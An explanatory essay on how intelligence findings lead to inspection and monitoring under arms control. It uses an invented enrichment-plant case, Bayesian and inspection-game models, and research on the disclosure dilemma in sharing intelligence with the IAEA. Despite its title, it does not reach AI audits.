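# How intelligence findings lead to inspection and monitoring, from arms control to AI audits

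## What does it mean to turn an intelligence finding into monitoring?

Turning an intelligence finding into monitoring means moving from one government's private suspicion about a place to regular observation of that place by people whom other governments believe. Arms control treaties limit or forbid certain weapons, and most give the parties some way to check on one another. National intelligence agencies and inspectorates do most of this checking. Intelligence agencies collect information in secret for their own governments. Inspectorates have a mandate to visit sites, take samples and report, under rules that many governments have accepted. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, regards their strengths as complementary. Agencies are better at uncovering early evidence of hidden activity, while inspectorates can go to a site and confirm or disprove an allegation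 because states see them as legitimate.

Inspectors need intelligence to know where else to look, because they spend most of their time at sites that a state has declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the record of nuclear inspections and found that the older system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

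An intelligence finding is a judgement, based on secret or open sources, that a party is probably doing something forbidden or dangerous. The evidence may come from spies, defectors, trade records or the press. It may also come from national technical means, which are the satellites, signals interception and other remote collection that a state itself uses to check on a treaty.

UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from a United Nations research institute and a London research centre, treats monitoring as the means of getting information and verification as the whole process that ends in a judgement about compliance. Monitoring is used slightly more narrowly here, to mean repeated or continuous observation of known sites, materials or activities. A panel of government experts, in a report published by the United Nations (2007), defined verification in much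 the same way as the handbook. It added that the obligation being verified may come from a treaty or from a decision of a body such as the UN Security Council, so a state can be inspected without having negotiated the terms.

### Who can inspect and who can compel

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna has worked since 1957 to spread peaceful nuclear technology and prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check the declaration. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) stresses that the standard agreement covers all the material a state should have declared, not only what it did declare. The agency can measure, sample, ask questions and report, but it cannot force its way into a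 site. Its Board of Governors, a body of member states, can find a state in non-compliance and refer the matter to the Security Council.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, does comparable work under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors visit declared chemical plants and watch over the destruction of stockpiles. The convention also gives each member a right that has no counterpart in nuclear safeguards: a government that suspects another can itself request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection at a site of the other state. A government with a nuclear suspicion can only inform the IAEA, which then decides whether to ask for access. (Baker uses "challenge inspection" more loosely, for some IAEA visits as well.)

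The Security Council is the only one of the three bodies that can compel a state to act. It can impose sanctions, authorise force or order a state to admit inspectors, but any of five of its fifteen members can veto these measures. It has also twice created its own inspectorate for Iraq.

### Six steps, and a hall in a hillside

The route from finding to monitoring has six steps:

1. A state obtains a finding.
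2. It passes the finding to an inspectorate.
3. A rule permits a demand for access.
4. Inspectors test the finding.
5. Standing monitoring follows.
6. Other states respond to the result, or to a refusal.

An invented case shows what each of them involves. Kestria belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and runs one declared plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, to a few per cent for fuel and far more for a weapon. As Baker explains, operators can rearrange centrifuges that make fuel-grade uranium so that they make weapons-grade uranium instead. Kestria's neighbour, Norvane, has satellite pictures of a new hall in a Kestrian hillside with an unusually heavy power line. Customs data show a Kestrian trading firm buying electrical drives suited to centrifuges. An engineer who has left Kestria says that former colleagues are installing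 centrifuges in the hall. Norvane's analysts conclude that it is probably an undeclared enrichment plant. If they are right, Kestria is already in breach, because a state must give the IAEA preliminary information on a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one.

Norvane's finding falls well short of proof. Drives of this kind also run pumps, a metal works needs heavy power too, and the engineer may want asylum or money. UNIDIR and VERTIC rightly note that several sources can reveal more together than they do separately, but this holds only as far as the sources are independent. If the customs data led the analysts to the hillside, and an interviewer then asked the engineer about that hillside by name, Norvane has something closer to one source than three. The United Nations panel conceded that for some activities, such as buying dual-use goods, a violation may be impossible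 to detect or to confirm as illicit. Even if Norvane is right, it may fail to persuade other governments, because they cannot question the engineer and, as Baker notes, satellite images can be ambiguous and a document from an intelligence agency might be a fake.

Norvane does not have to go to the inspectors. It could bomb the hall, but it would then be treating the finding as proof and burying the evidence that might have settled the question. It could impose sanctions, but the work in the hall might continue. It could accuse Kestria publicly, which would put pressure on Kestria but also tell it what to hide. Or it could wait and collect more intelligence. The risk of waiting depends on how far Kestria has got. The IAEA estimates that a state with its workshops ready would need three to twelve months to turn low-enriched uranium into finished bomb components, one to three weeks if it started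 from highly enriched uranium oxide, and seven to ten days from highly enriched metal. Another month of watching carries little risk while builders are still pouring concrete, but much more once the hall holds 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, the amount from which the agency can no longer rule out a bomb.

If Norvane approaches the IAEA, what it brings will count as "third party information", the agency's category for material that states volunteer about other states, including what they have collected by national means. No nuclear arms control treaty requires a government to share such material, and Baker calls the practice voluntary, informal and inconsistent. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI observes that verification has close ties to the gathering of sensitive military intelligence, and Norvane faces a disclosure dilemma because revealing the violation could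 expose the sources and methods that uncovered it. It may keep quiet to protect the engineer's family, in which case the sequence can end without anyone outside Norvane knowing it had begun, or it may pass on a hint too vague to act on. If Norvane does share its material, the agency will not take it on trust. Its analysts will compare it with Kestria's own declarations, past inspection results, commercial satellite images and trade records, and may find that it does not fit.

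If it does fit, the IAEA needs a right to inspect the hall. Kestria has accepted an additional protocol, a supplement to the safeguards agreement that widens inspectors' access, so the agency can name the hall and ask to take environmental samples there. Without the protocol, it would have to request a special inspection, a non-routine inspection for cases where the information a state has made available is not enough to verify its declarations. That requires consultations with the state, which a government can usually use to delay. If Kestria had never joined the treaty, the agency would have no rule to invoke, because, as UNIDIR and VERTIC point out, a verification system cannot legally verify compliance by states outside the treaty.

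Kestria replies that the hall is a metal works with a valuable secret process. The rules have to work whether or not this is true, so they provide for managed access, in which the inspected party can shield unrelated secrets, for instance by draping machines or fixing the inspectors' route, while the inspectors answer the question at issue. Under the additional protocol, the shielding must not prevent the agency from doing what it needs for credible assurance that the place holds no undeclared nuclear material or activity. If a state says it cannot provide access at all, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means or at adjacent locations. Here, that could mean soil and plant samples from the slope outside.

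For the test, at least two inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths from a kit packed in a clean room. Only one of them touches the cloth. Before they go in, they also swipe their own hands and clothing, because a few grains carried over from the last plant they visited could falsely implicate a site. A laboratory then picks out single particles, thousandths of a millimetre across, and measures their isotopes. In dust from fuel production, uranium-235 should make up a few per cent of the uranium. Suppose the laboratory finds some grains at 20 per cent. Someone has handled uranium of that grade, which metal works do not use. The agency cannot tell from the grains who enriched it, or whether it came in on second-hand equipment. But it now has physical evidence, gathered by its own staff, and can ask Kestria questions that it could not have asked on the word of an anonymous engineer.

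Clean swipes would be harder to interpret. They would fit a hall that never held centrifuges, one that still awaits them, and perhaps one that Kestria emptied and scrubbed during the consultations. They would also fit a finding that correctly identified the programme but got the location wrong. The IAEA says it cannot give absolute assurance. UNIDIR and VERTIC describe a further danger, rare in their view, that a cheating state will use the verification system to claim a "clean bill of health". A negative result should still lower Norvane's confidence, by an amount that depends on how quickly the inspectors got in and how much of the hall they could reach.

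Now suppose that Kestria gives way, admits to a "research plant", declares it and promises to enrich to no more than 5 per cent. The inspectors have established what was in the hall on the day they came. Kestria could rearrange the centrifuges the week after they leave, and so a single inspection, however thorough, settles little about a plant that goes on running. What the agency needs from now on is continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the monitored material is and how much there is. It starts by checking the layout of the hall against the design that Kestria has declared, and by measuring the stock. It need not measure everything. The IAEA works out the size of its sample with the formula

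n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of containers, β is the chance of missing a diversion that the agency is prepared to accept, and D is the smallest number of containers that a cheat would have to empty to get the quantity of concern. For low-enriched uranium that quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. If Kestria holds 100 containers with 7.5 kilograms each, D is 10, and inspectors who want a 90 per cent chance of catching the theft must measure 21 of them. For an even chance, 7 will do. (The formula assumes that measurement error is negligible.)

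Seals and cameras then help the inspectors rely on their earlier measurements. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, although it cannot prevent this, and while it is intact the inspectors have less to measure again. If it is broken, the agency must measure again before it can say whether anyone has taken material. If a camera fails or Kestria removes it, the inspectors can recount the containers, but they cannot reconstruct what the centrifuges produced in the meantime. Inspectors also visit the centrifuge halls at short notice to look for changes in the piping and take fresh swipes. The equipment covers only the places where it is installed. If Kestria builds a second hall elsewhere, the cameras in the first will not show it, and the inspectors will again depend on someone else's finding.

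It is then up to the governments on the Board of Governors to decide whether Kestria's late declaration amounts to non-compliance and whether to refer the case to the UN Security Council. If Kestria had turned the inspectors away, the Board would have had less evidence, but it could still have considered the refusal. The IAEA lists being denied access it has a right to as an example of a possible anomaly, meaning a condition that might result from diversion or that hinders the agency from drawing a conclusion about the state. A state may refuse out of guilt, out of pride, or to protect some other secret. If the case reaches the Council, it may impose sanctions, or a veto may leave the inspectors' report without consequences. UNIDIR and VERTIC stress that verification cannot substitute for enforcement and can do little to deter a party that does not care about getting caught. The response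 can also fail when a state has cooperated. If the swipes had come back clean and Norvane had kept its sanctions in place anyway, or bombed the hall, Kestria would have gained nothing by opening it, and the next government with a suspicious building would have had less reason to let inspectors in.

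## When does a suspicious state gain more from inspection than from force?

Norvane gains more from an inspection than from an immediate attack only if the result could change what Norvane does. Some invented numbers show when that is possible.

Suppose Norvane's analysts initially put the probability of a hidden programme in Kestria at 30 per cent. Suppose also that the satellite pictures, the customs data and the engineer, treated as a single source, report 80 per cent of real programmes and falsely report a programme in 20 per cent of innocent states. Out of 1,000 states like Kestria, 300 would have a programme, and the source would report 240 of them. It would also falsely report 140 of the 700 innocent states. A report would therefore be right in 240 cases out of 380, so receiving one raises Norvane's estimate from 30 to 63 per cent.

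Norvane attacks if the probability is above 50 per cent. Any such threshold rests on a judgement about two mistakes. Let L be the loss to Norvane from leaving a real programme alone, and M the loss from bombing an innocent country. If p is the probability of a programme, attacking is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)M, which means when p is above M/(L + M). A threshold of 50 per cent fits a government that considers the two mistakes equally bad. At 63 per cent, that government attacks. (If the source had given false reports in 40 per cent of innocent cases instead of 20, its report would have brought Norvane only to 46 per cent, and there would have been no attack to prevent.)

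Now suppose that inspectors go in first and would find a real programme 70 per cent of the time. In the 380 reported cases, they would find 168 of the 240 programmes and miss 72. The 140 innocent states would also get a clean result. After a clean inspection, the probability of a programme is therefore 72 in 212, or 34 per cent, and Norvane holds back.

| Norvane's policy in the 380 reported cases | Innocent states bombed | Real programmes left alone |
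|---|---|---|
| Attack at once | 140 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 240 |
| Attack only if inspectors find something (70% detection) | 0 | 72 |
| Attack only if inspectors find something (40% detection) | 0 | 144 |

With 70 per cent detection, inspection roughly halves the number of mistakes, from 140 to 72. With 40 per cent detection it makes slightly more of them than an immediate attack would. A clean result would then leave the probability at 51 per cent, and Norvane would bomb Kestria whatever the inspectors reported. The break-even point comes where inspectors miss exactly as many programmes as there are innocent states to spare. If d is the detection rate, Norvane needs 240(1 − d) to be less than 140, so d must exceed 5/12, or about 42 per cent. For any threshold t the condition is

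d > 1 − [t/(1 − t)] × [(1 − p)/p]

A government that fears a missed programme more than a mistaken war, and so attacks if it puts the chance of a programme above 30 per cent, would need an inspection with a detection rate of 75 per cent. The same inspection can therefore be enough for one government and useless to another, even when both have read the same intelligence.

The calculation assumes that inspectors never report a programme that does not exist. This matters little, because if they wrongly condemned 5 per cent of innocent states, the probability that Kestria has a programme after a clean result would be 35 per cent instead of 34. It matters much more whether the inspectors' misses are independent of the source's mistakes. A second clean visit would lower Norvane's estimate to 13 per cent if it had a fresh 70 per cent chance of finding a real programme, but if the source named the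 wrong hillside, a second visit to the same hall would add almost nothing. The calculation also assumes that Norvane believes the inspectors. Its most doubtful assumptions are that Kestria lets them in whether or not it is guilty, and that an attack would work as well after the inspection as before it.

### What it takes to deter a violation

So far the 30 per cent has been a given, but it depends on what Kestria expects to get away with. Suppose that an undetected violation gains Kestria 1, a detected one costs it 4, and compliance brings it 0. If inspectors come with probability q and detect 70 per cent of violations, Kestria's expected gain from cheating is

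(1 − 0.7q) × 1 − 0.7q × 4 = 1 − 3.5q

This falls to zero when q is 2/7, so inspection deters Kestria once its probability is at least 29 per cent. Deterrence depends on the overall chance of getting caught, which has to reach 20 per cent. More frequent inspections can make up for less effective ones, but inspectors who would detect fewer than 20 per cent of violations could not deter Kestria even if they were certain to come. If a divided Security Council reduced Kestria's loss from detection to 1, the required probability of inspection would rise from 29 to 71 per cent.

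Game theorists have studied problems of this kind, called inspection games, since the 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines such a game as one between an inspector, who checks whether someone keeps a legal obligation, and an inspectee, who may have an interest in breaking it. The aim is to find an inspection scheme that, ideally, makes legal behaviour the inspectee's best choice. Unlike in ordinary quality control, the inspectee takes the inspector's methods into account when deciding what to do. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a memorandum for the American research organisation RAND, considers an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons off an assembly line or seismic events that might be nuclear tests. A party to the treaty might tamper with the whole collection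 of items or events to make a violation harder to find.

Suppose the inspectors have one visit to use in the next two months and always detect a violation in a month when they come. If they always came in the first month, Kestria would cheat in the second. If they always saved the visit, it would cheat in the first. The timing therefore has to be unpredictable, but the two months should not be equally likely. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula that puts the probability of a first-month visit at only 1/6. If Kestria cheats at once, it gains 1 five times in six and loses 4 one time in six, an average gain of 1/6. If it waits, there is a 1/6 chance that the inspectors use up their visit and leave the second month free, which is also worth 1/6, so Kestria cannot do better by choosing one month over the other. The later month is the more likely one for a visit because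 an early visit leaves the rest of the period unguarded.

For n periods, m visits and a penalty b times the size of the gain, the probability of a visit in the first period is

p = s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) b^(m − i), summed over i from 0 to m

(C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n.) With three visits in twelve months and a penalty of 4, the chance of a visit in the first month is about 16 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if the visits were spread evenly. The formula does not depend on how many violations Kestria has already got away with, so inspectors can use it even though they do not normally learn what happened in the months when they stayed away.

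An inspector can announce the odds of a visit while keeping the dates secret. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys a variant called leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. In von Stengel's version, the inspector publicly commits to the same random schedule, and the inspectee then acts legally as long as any visits remain. Kestria would comply in the first month and cheat in the second only if the inspectors had already come, which happens one time in six.

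These models are easier to solve than to apply. A book chapter, *Inspector Leadership*, doubts whether a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is always the other's gain, describes arms control. Both sides want to avoid false alarms, and the vast majority of inspected states comply. The IAEA also has to divide its staff between many countries. In a model of two inspected states, *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* finds that the best division depends on how detection improves with effort. If each extra inspector improves detection more than the last, the agency should pick one state at random and concentrate on it. If each improves it less, the agency should spread its effort over both. Nobody has observed enough hidden programmes to measure this relationship precisely, or to be confident of the 70 per cent used here. The models are still useful for showing which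 quantities matter and roughly how they trade off.

### War without proof

Norvane's willingness to bomb Kestria at 63 per cent could be the result of calculation, for reasons that Debs and Monteiro (2014) set out in *Known Unknowns*. Scholars had usually traced preventive wars to large and rapid shifts in power caused by economic growth, which a rival cannot easily forbid. Debs and Monteiro point out that most such shifts come from military investments, which a government can choose not to make. In their model, if the investment is perfectly visible, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. But if the investment might go undetected, the weaker state is tempted to arm in secret before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence.

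By their argument, an innocent Kestria cannot end the danger simply by staying innocent, because Norvane cannot observe its innocence. Nor can Norvane solve the problem by promising never to act on suspicion, since that would make it safer for Kestria to arm in secret. The number of innocent states attacked also depends on how attractive an attack is. If new bombs or weaker air defences made an attack attractive enough that Norvane's threshold fell below its initial suspicion of 30 per cent, it would attack before any source had reported.

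*Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that models of this kind predict too much war because they commonly assume that states foresee shifts in power. When states must instead estimate those shifts from past and present capabilities, shifting power still causes wars, but fewer of them. This correction is fair to the models in general, but it helps Kestria less, because Norvane mainly doubts whether a programme exists at all, and more uncertainty about that can make an attack more likely.

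Inspection looks like the obvious remedy for hidden arming, and the costs of war should make both sides want it. Debs and Monteiro largely take the poor visibility of arming as given, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat it as the suspected state's choice and ask why such states so often stay closed to inspection.

### Inspections that make an attack easier

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, one that could arm and one that worries it will. In each period, the worried state either takes a costly step, such as attacking or building up its own arms, or offers a settlement. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to invest secretly in arms. An investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. The worried state detects it with probability τ, which is higher if the other state is open to monitoring.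 As in the Kestrian example, a violation can go undetected, but there are no false alarms.

A deal has to meet two conditions. It must first make secret cheating unattractive:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value that peace saves compared with the collapse of the deal, and so the most that the worried state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the other state would gain by becoming armed, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward that a cheat would lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the investment succeeds and everyone sees the result or because monitoring detects it earlier. The right side is the expected gain from investing minus its cost. Kestria faced the same calculation, except that the penalty is now the loss of a bargain. The condition sets a minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency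 requirement.

The second condition protects the state that opens up. Inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. If monitoring improves the worried state's war prospects so much that it prefers fighting to keeping the deal, it will break the deal. This security requirement therefore sets a maximum level of monitoring. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible, even though both states would prefer one to an arms race or a war.

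The same thing can happen to Kestria. Suppose that the inspectors must map the tunnels under the hillside to reach their 70 per cent detection rate, and that Norvane's air force gets the map. An attack would now be more likely to succeed and Norvane would lose fewer aircraft, so its threshold for attacking drops from 50 to 30 per cent. The inspectors find nothing and the probability falls to 34 per cent, which is below the old threshold but above the new one, so Norvane attacks. An innocent Kestria that foresees this will keep the inspectors out, because even if Norvane attacks anyway, it won't have the map.

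Coe and Vaynman conclude that if monitoring had no military side effects, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and the monitoring would never need to be perfect. On this view, secrecy about arming causes war only when the inspecting side cannot commit to not exploiting what it learns. That puts much of the responsibility on the accuser, whose conduct helps determine how much inspection the accused can safely accept.

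Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships. These took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check compliance. The powers reached no such agreement on armies or air forces, because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could quickly be put to military use and verification would have required inspectors. During the Cold War, talks on freezing strategic weapons failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later, after satellites had improved each side's view of the other.

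The negotiations on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, are more revealing because the proposed inspections changed while the weapons stayed the same. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to American stealth and radar technology. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed access to a single production plant and a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving it without revealing the design of the others. Both governments knew that some violations would go undetected, but they judged the arrangement good enough to sign the treaty.

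This is good evidence that the design of an inspection can make more agreements possible, but not that it was decisive here. A new Soviet leader took office in 1985, and Coe and Vaynman report that the political leadership had come to see the military's objections as a cover for waste and incompetence. They also note that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how important the cases are, but not how much of the spending resulted from the conflict between transparency and security, since rivals that could have inspected each other safely might still have failed to agree for other reasons. Coe and Vaynman see the same pattern in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have gathered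 information on targets.

### Delay and refusal

Advocates of force often object that inspection gives a violator time. As with waiting for more intelligence, the risk depends on how advanced the programme is. Let w be the chance that a real programme gets beyond the reach of an attack while the inspectors are at work. In the 380 reported cases, Norvane then benefits only from the 168(1 − w) programmes that inspectors find in time. Inspection is better than an immediate attack if that number exceeds 100, which means w must be below about 40 per cent. For a half-built hall w is close to zero, but if Kestria already has highly enriched uranium, a month of consultations could raise it well above that.

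Coe and Vaynman offer a partial answer. If monitoring were perfect, a state that cheated on a deal would arm no faster than it would without one, and the other side would respond no more slowly and would at least know what was happening. This assumes that the other side can still respond. Norvane would find it harder to bomb a hall with United Nations inspectors inside, and Kestria could move its centrifuges once it had notice of a visit. But Kestria could not easily keep enriching in a hall where inspectors were taking samples, so their presence may delay Kestria as well. The objection is stronger the slower the inspections and the more advanced the programme.

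The other objection concerns states that refuse inspection. An innocent state may refuse because it has other secrets to protect, yet many governments treat refusal as close to a confession. British officials resisted inspection between the wars partly because their stocks of war material had sunk to what the Admiralty called "a dangerously low level". If France had learned of this, it would have had reason to doubt Britain's guarantee against a German attack. Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear for the regime's survival, but senior American officials took it as a sign of hidden weapons.

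Suppose 90 per cent of guilty states and 60 per cent of innocent ones would refuse an inspection. Of the 380 reported states, 216 guilty and 84 innocent ones would refuse, so a refusal raises the probability of a programme only from 63 to 72 per cent. Without the source's report, the same refusal would raise it from 30 to 39 per cent. The objection is right that a refusal is weak evidence, and a government that attacks a state merely for refusing is making a mistake.

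That does not do much for an innocent Kestria, however. Norvane was already above its threshold when it asked for the inspection, and a refusal that proves nothing leaves it there. Kestria needs to bring the probability down, and even agreeing to an inspection would help. Only 24 guilty states and 56 innocent ones would accept, so acceptance alone lowers the probability to 30 per cent, before anyone has taken a swipe. (A guilty state that understood this would accept more often, and the signal would weaken.)

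Both sides would gain from rules that make it less dangerous for innocent states to accept inspection. If managed access protected Kestria's other secrets well enough that only 10 per cent of innocent states still refused, the probability that a refusing state had a programme would be 94 per cent, and Norvane would have much better grounds for treating refusal as a warning. Coe and Vaynman suggest going further, with a third party that gets the access it needs and reveals only whether the state complies. In principle this removes the conflict between transparency and security, but Norvane has to trust the third party to report a violation, and Kestria has to trust it not to pass the map of the tunnels to Norvane. Kestria will find that harder to believe if the inspectors have come because Norvane's intelligence service told them where to look.

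## How can inspectors receive secret intelligence and still be believed?

Inspectors who act on secret intelligence need the trust of governments that want opposite things from them. Norvane wants nobody outside a few offices in Vienna to know what it has passed on. Kestria and the governments that will vote on its case want to know why the inspectors chose that hillside and who told them about it. The IAEA will appear to be working for Norvane if it protects Norvane's secrets no matter what, but Norvane will stop sharing intelligence if the IAEA tells the others everything.

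Acton notes that arms control agreements generally allow states to share intelligence with inspectors, but that the practice is controversial. He thinks it carries risks for both sides but is critical to effective verification, because an intelligence agency that has found a suspicious building cannot go in and take samples. He says sharing became more common during the IAEA's investigation of Iran, which also started a long dispute about whether the IAEA should have relied on the intelligence it received.

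### Why a state keeps quiet about a violation

The political scientists Carnegie and Carson named the disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). A state faces this dilemma when it would gain from proving another state's violation but would suffer if everyone learned how it knew. They call the gain an incrimination benefit and the harm an adaptation cost. The harm arises when others adapt, for example by arresting a spy, changing a general's telephone or moving the next project underground.

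During the war in Bosnia, Germany released aerial photographs of mass graves, and Serb forces went back to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence. After the United States published its pictures of Soviet missiles in Cuba, the director of the CIA circulated an assessment concluding that the publicity had damaged American intelligence collection. In 1978, American officials had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading them about a secret nuclear weapons programme. They recognised that publicity would help other countries act against the programme, but kept the information to themselves.

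Deciding whether to share intelligence is hard only when sharing it would both help and harm the state that holds it. A state usually has nothing to gain from proving an ally's violation, and it has little left to protect once its secret is out. For example, American, British and French leaders revealed a hidden Iranian enrichment plant near Qom in September 2009, after Iran had realised that foreign agencies knew of it and had sent the IAEA a short, vague letter.

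Norvane could remove the sensitive details, which intelligence services call scrubbing, and publish only its conclusion. Carnegie and Carson think this usually fails, because other governments know that the accuser has a stake in the outcome and need those details to check its claim. Showing the full material only to close allies is not enough either. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence on a country suspected of nuclear violations, but it also needs the votes of countries such as Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's Board.

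One solution is to share the intelligence with an international organisation that has a confidentiality system, meaning rules and equipment that limit who can see sensitive material. The organisation checks the details and publishes only its conclusions. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia introduced protections of this kind, including more closed hearings. The United States had long withheld evidence from the tribunal, but then disclosed intelligence that helped prosecutors indict the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

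Invented numbers show how safe the system has to be. Suppose that proving Kestria's violation is worth 4 to Norvane, and that losing its engineer and its other sources would cost it 10. Full publication would leave Norvane 6 worse off. If the IAEA has a 20 per cent chance of leaking the material, the expected cost of telling it is only 2, and Norvane comes out ahead as long as the agency's word convinces other governments. More generally, let B be the benefit, A the adaptation cost, v the chance that the agency investigates and convinces others, and ℓ the chance of a leak. Norvane shares its finding if

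vB > ℓA

Norvane can tolerate a leak risk of up to 40 per cent if the agency is certain to be believed, but only 20 per cent if the chance of that is one in two. An inspectorate that loses its credibility will therefore receive fewer tips, even if it has never leaked anything. Secrecy does not have to be perfect, and practitioners do not expect it to be. One told Carnegie and Carson that members of his organisation assumed a few states known for cyber espionage could get into some of its systems. Members continued to use those systems because they still kept out almost everyone else.

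### Did better secrecy bring in more intelligence?

After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA discovered that Iraq had an advanced nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had appeared to comply fully with its safeguards obligations, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Policy and the IAEA* (2002). Until then, the agency had mainly checked what members reported about themselves. It now began to accept intelligence from members about one another and to develop better ways to protect that intelligence.

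In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) used this change to test their argument, with new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and the full set of nuclear proliferation cases. They found that after the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. For the book, they added interviews, archival research and, according to a review in *Ethics & International Affairs* ("Briefly Noted", 2021), data on how 106 international organisations handle sensitive information. Almost half had some confidential process for it.

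The book's case studies compare the periods before and after a reform. This comparison is good evidence that the dilemma exists, because it reveals governments that withheld important findings for years. It is weaker evidence that better secrecy increased sharing, because much else changed at the same time. Iraq's deception gave governments a new reason to share and the agency a new reason to ask. Carnegie and Carson argue that the end of the Cold War made reform politically possible. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a research institute in Washington, reports that the agency also sought new methods and technologies for finding undeclared activities, and in one case new legal authority. Any of these changes could have brought in more tips or discouraged secret building, even if the agency had protected secrets no better than before.

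Secret disclosures are also hard to count, because researchers can find only those that left a trace in a document, an interview or the press. If the reform made the agency better at keeping secrets, the later count is too low and understates the reform's effect, but closer press attention after Iraq would have made the count too high. The fall in suspected facilities is ambiguous as well, since a state that fears discovery may give up its plans or hide them better.

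One prediction of the theory helps to separate these explanations. States should share more about their rivals but not about their allies, whereas general enthusiasm for non-proliferation would increase tips about everyone. Suppose that tips about rivals rose from 10 to 50 per cent of cases and tips about allies from 10 to 15. Enthusiasm might explain 5 points of the 40-point rise for rivals, but not easily the other 35. The book also covers a body for investment disputes that weakened its confidentiality system after leaks and a crisis of legitimacy. A single event such as the discovery in Iraq cannot explain changes in both directions across several organisations. Protection for sources probably matters to the states that supply intelligence, but the evidence does not show how much of the increase at the IAEA it caused.

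Protecting intelligence is not enough by itself to make states share it. The United States briefed the agency about a suspected Syrian reactor only in April 2008, seven months after Israel had bombed it, although the agency had been receiving intelligence for well over a decade. States may also stay silent for reasons other than protecting their sources. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken a rule, because it shows how often states break it and makes each violation look more threatening to others. A government that worries about this would have to trust inspectors to keep their conclusions secret as well as its sources.

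### The influence of those who supply the tips

A state can influence whom inspectors investigate by giving or withholding intelligence. Carnegie and Carson regard this as a subtle form of power and a drawback of their solution. According to Ethics & International Affairs, the United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country does, and their book argues that this has led to closer scrutiny of non-allies such as Iran than of allies such as Pakistan.

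That comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the IAEA may inspect only particular facilities there, and it would have scrutinised Iran more closely even without American help. Egypt, a treaty member and long-standing American partner, is a better comparison. In *The IAEA Reports on Egypt* (2009), Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, examined the agency's report for 2008 and concluded that the agency's apparent reluctance to report its findings fully and promptly put its credibility at stake. Such reluctance does not prove American influence, but other suspects can complain about the precedent.

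Carnegie and Carson reply that an organisation can analyse its information fairly even if the supply is lopsided. This is true of each finding on its own. But suppose five hidden plants are in countries that Norvane dislikes and five are in countries it protects, and Norvane reports only the first five. The inspectors may judge all five cases correctly and still give the impression that only Norvane's enemies cheat. They can reduce the bias by accepting tips from many governments and by using commercial satellite pictures and trade data to search places that nobody has told them about.

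### How to handle a tip

Norvane now has to deliver its material. Jenkins, in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, cites an account of how governments do this by Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, who both worked at the agency during the early years of the Iran investigation. A government usually gives its documents or files to a special assistant in the Director General's office or to the head of safeguards, but it may instead invite officials to a closed briefing at its embassy. A briefing is safer for Norvane because it doesn't have to leave any papers behind, but it gives the agency's analysts much less to examine. Either way, the analysts need a record of exactly what Norvane told them and when, so that they will notice if the story changes.

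The next task is to restrict access, which Carnegie and Carson say requires labels for levels of sensitivity, a list of staff who may see each item, safes, encryption, and penalties for unauthorised disclosure. Staff at one secretariat described building a separate, secure computer system for sensitive technical details. Suppliers often deal with only a few named people, and small offices tend to leak less than large ones.

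Inspection agencies can also keep more secret than they need to protect their sources. The National Security Archive's *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* reports that the IAEA's Board adopted a policy for releasing older documents after a 1996 proposal, but never published the policy. Keeping ordinary paperwork secret doesn't protect sources, and it makes outsiders more suspicious of the secrecy that is needed to protect them.

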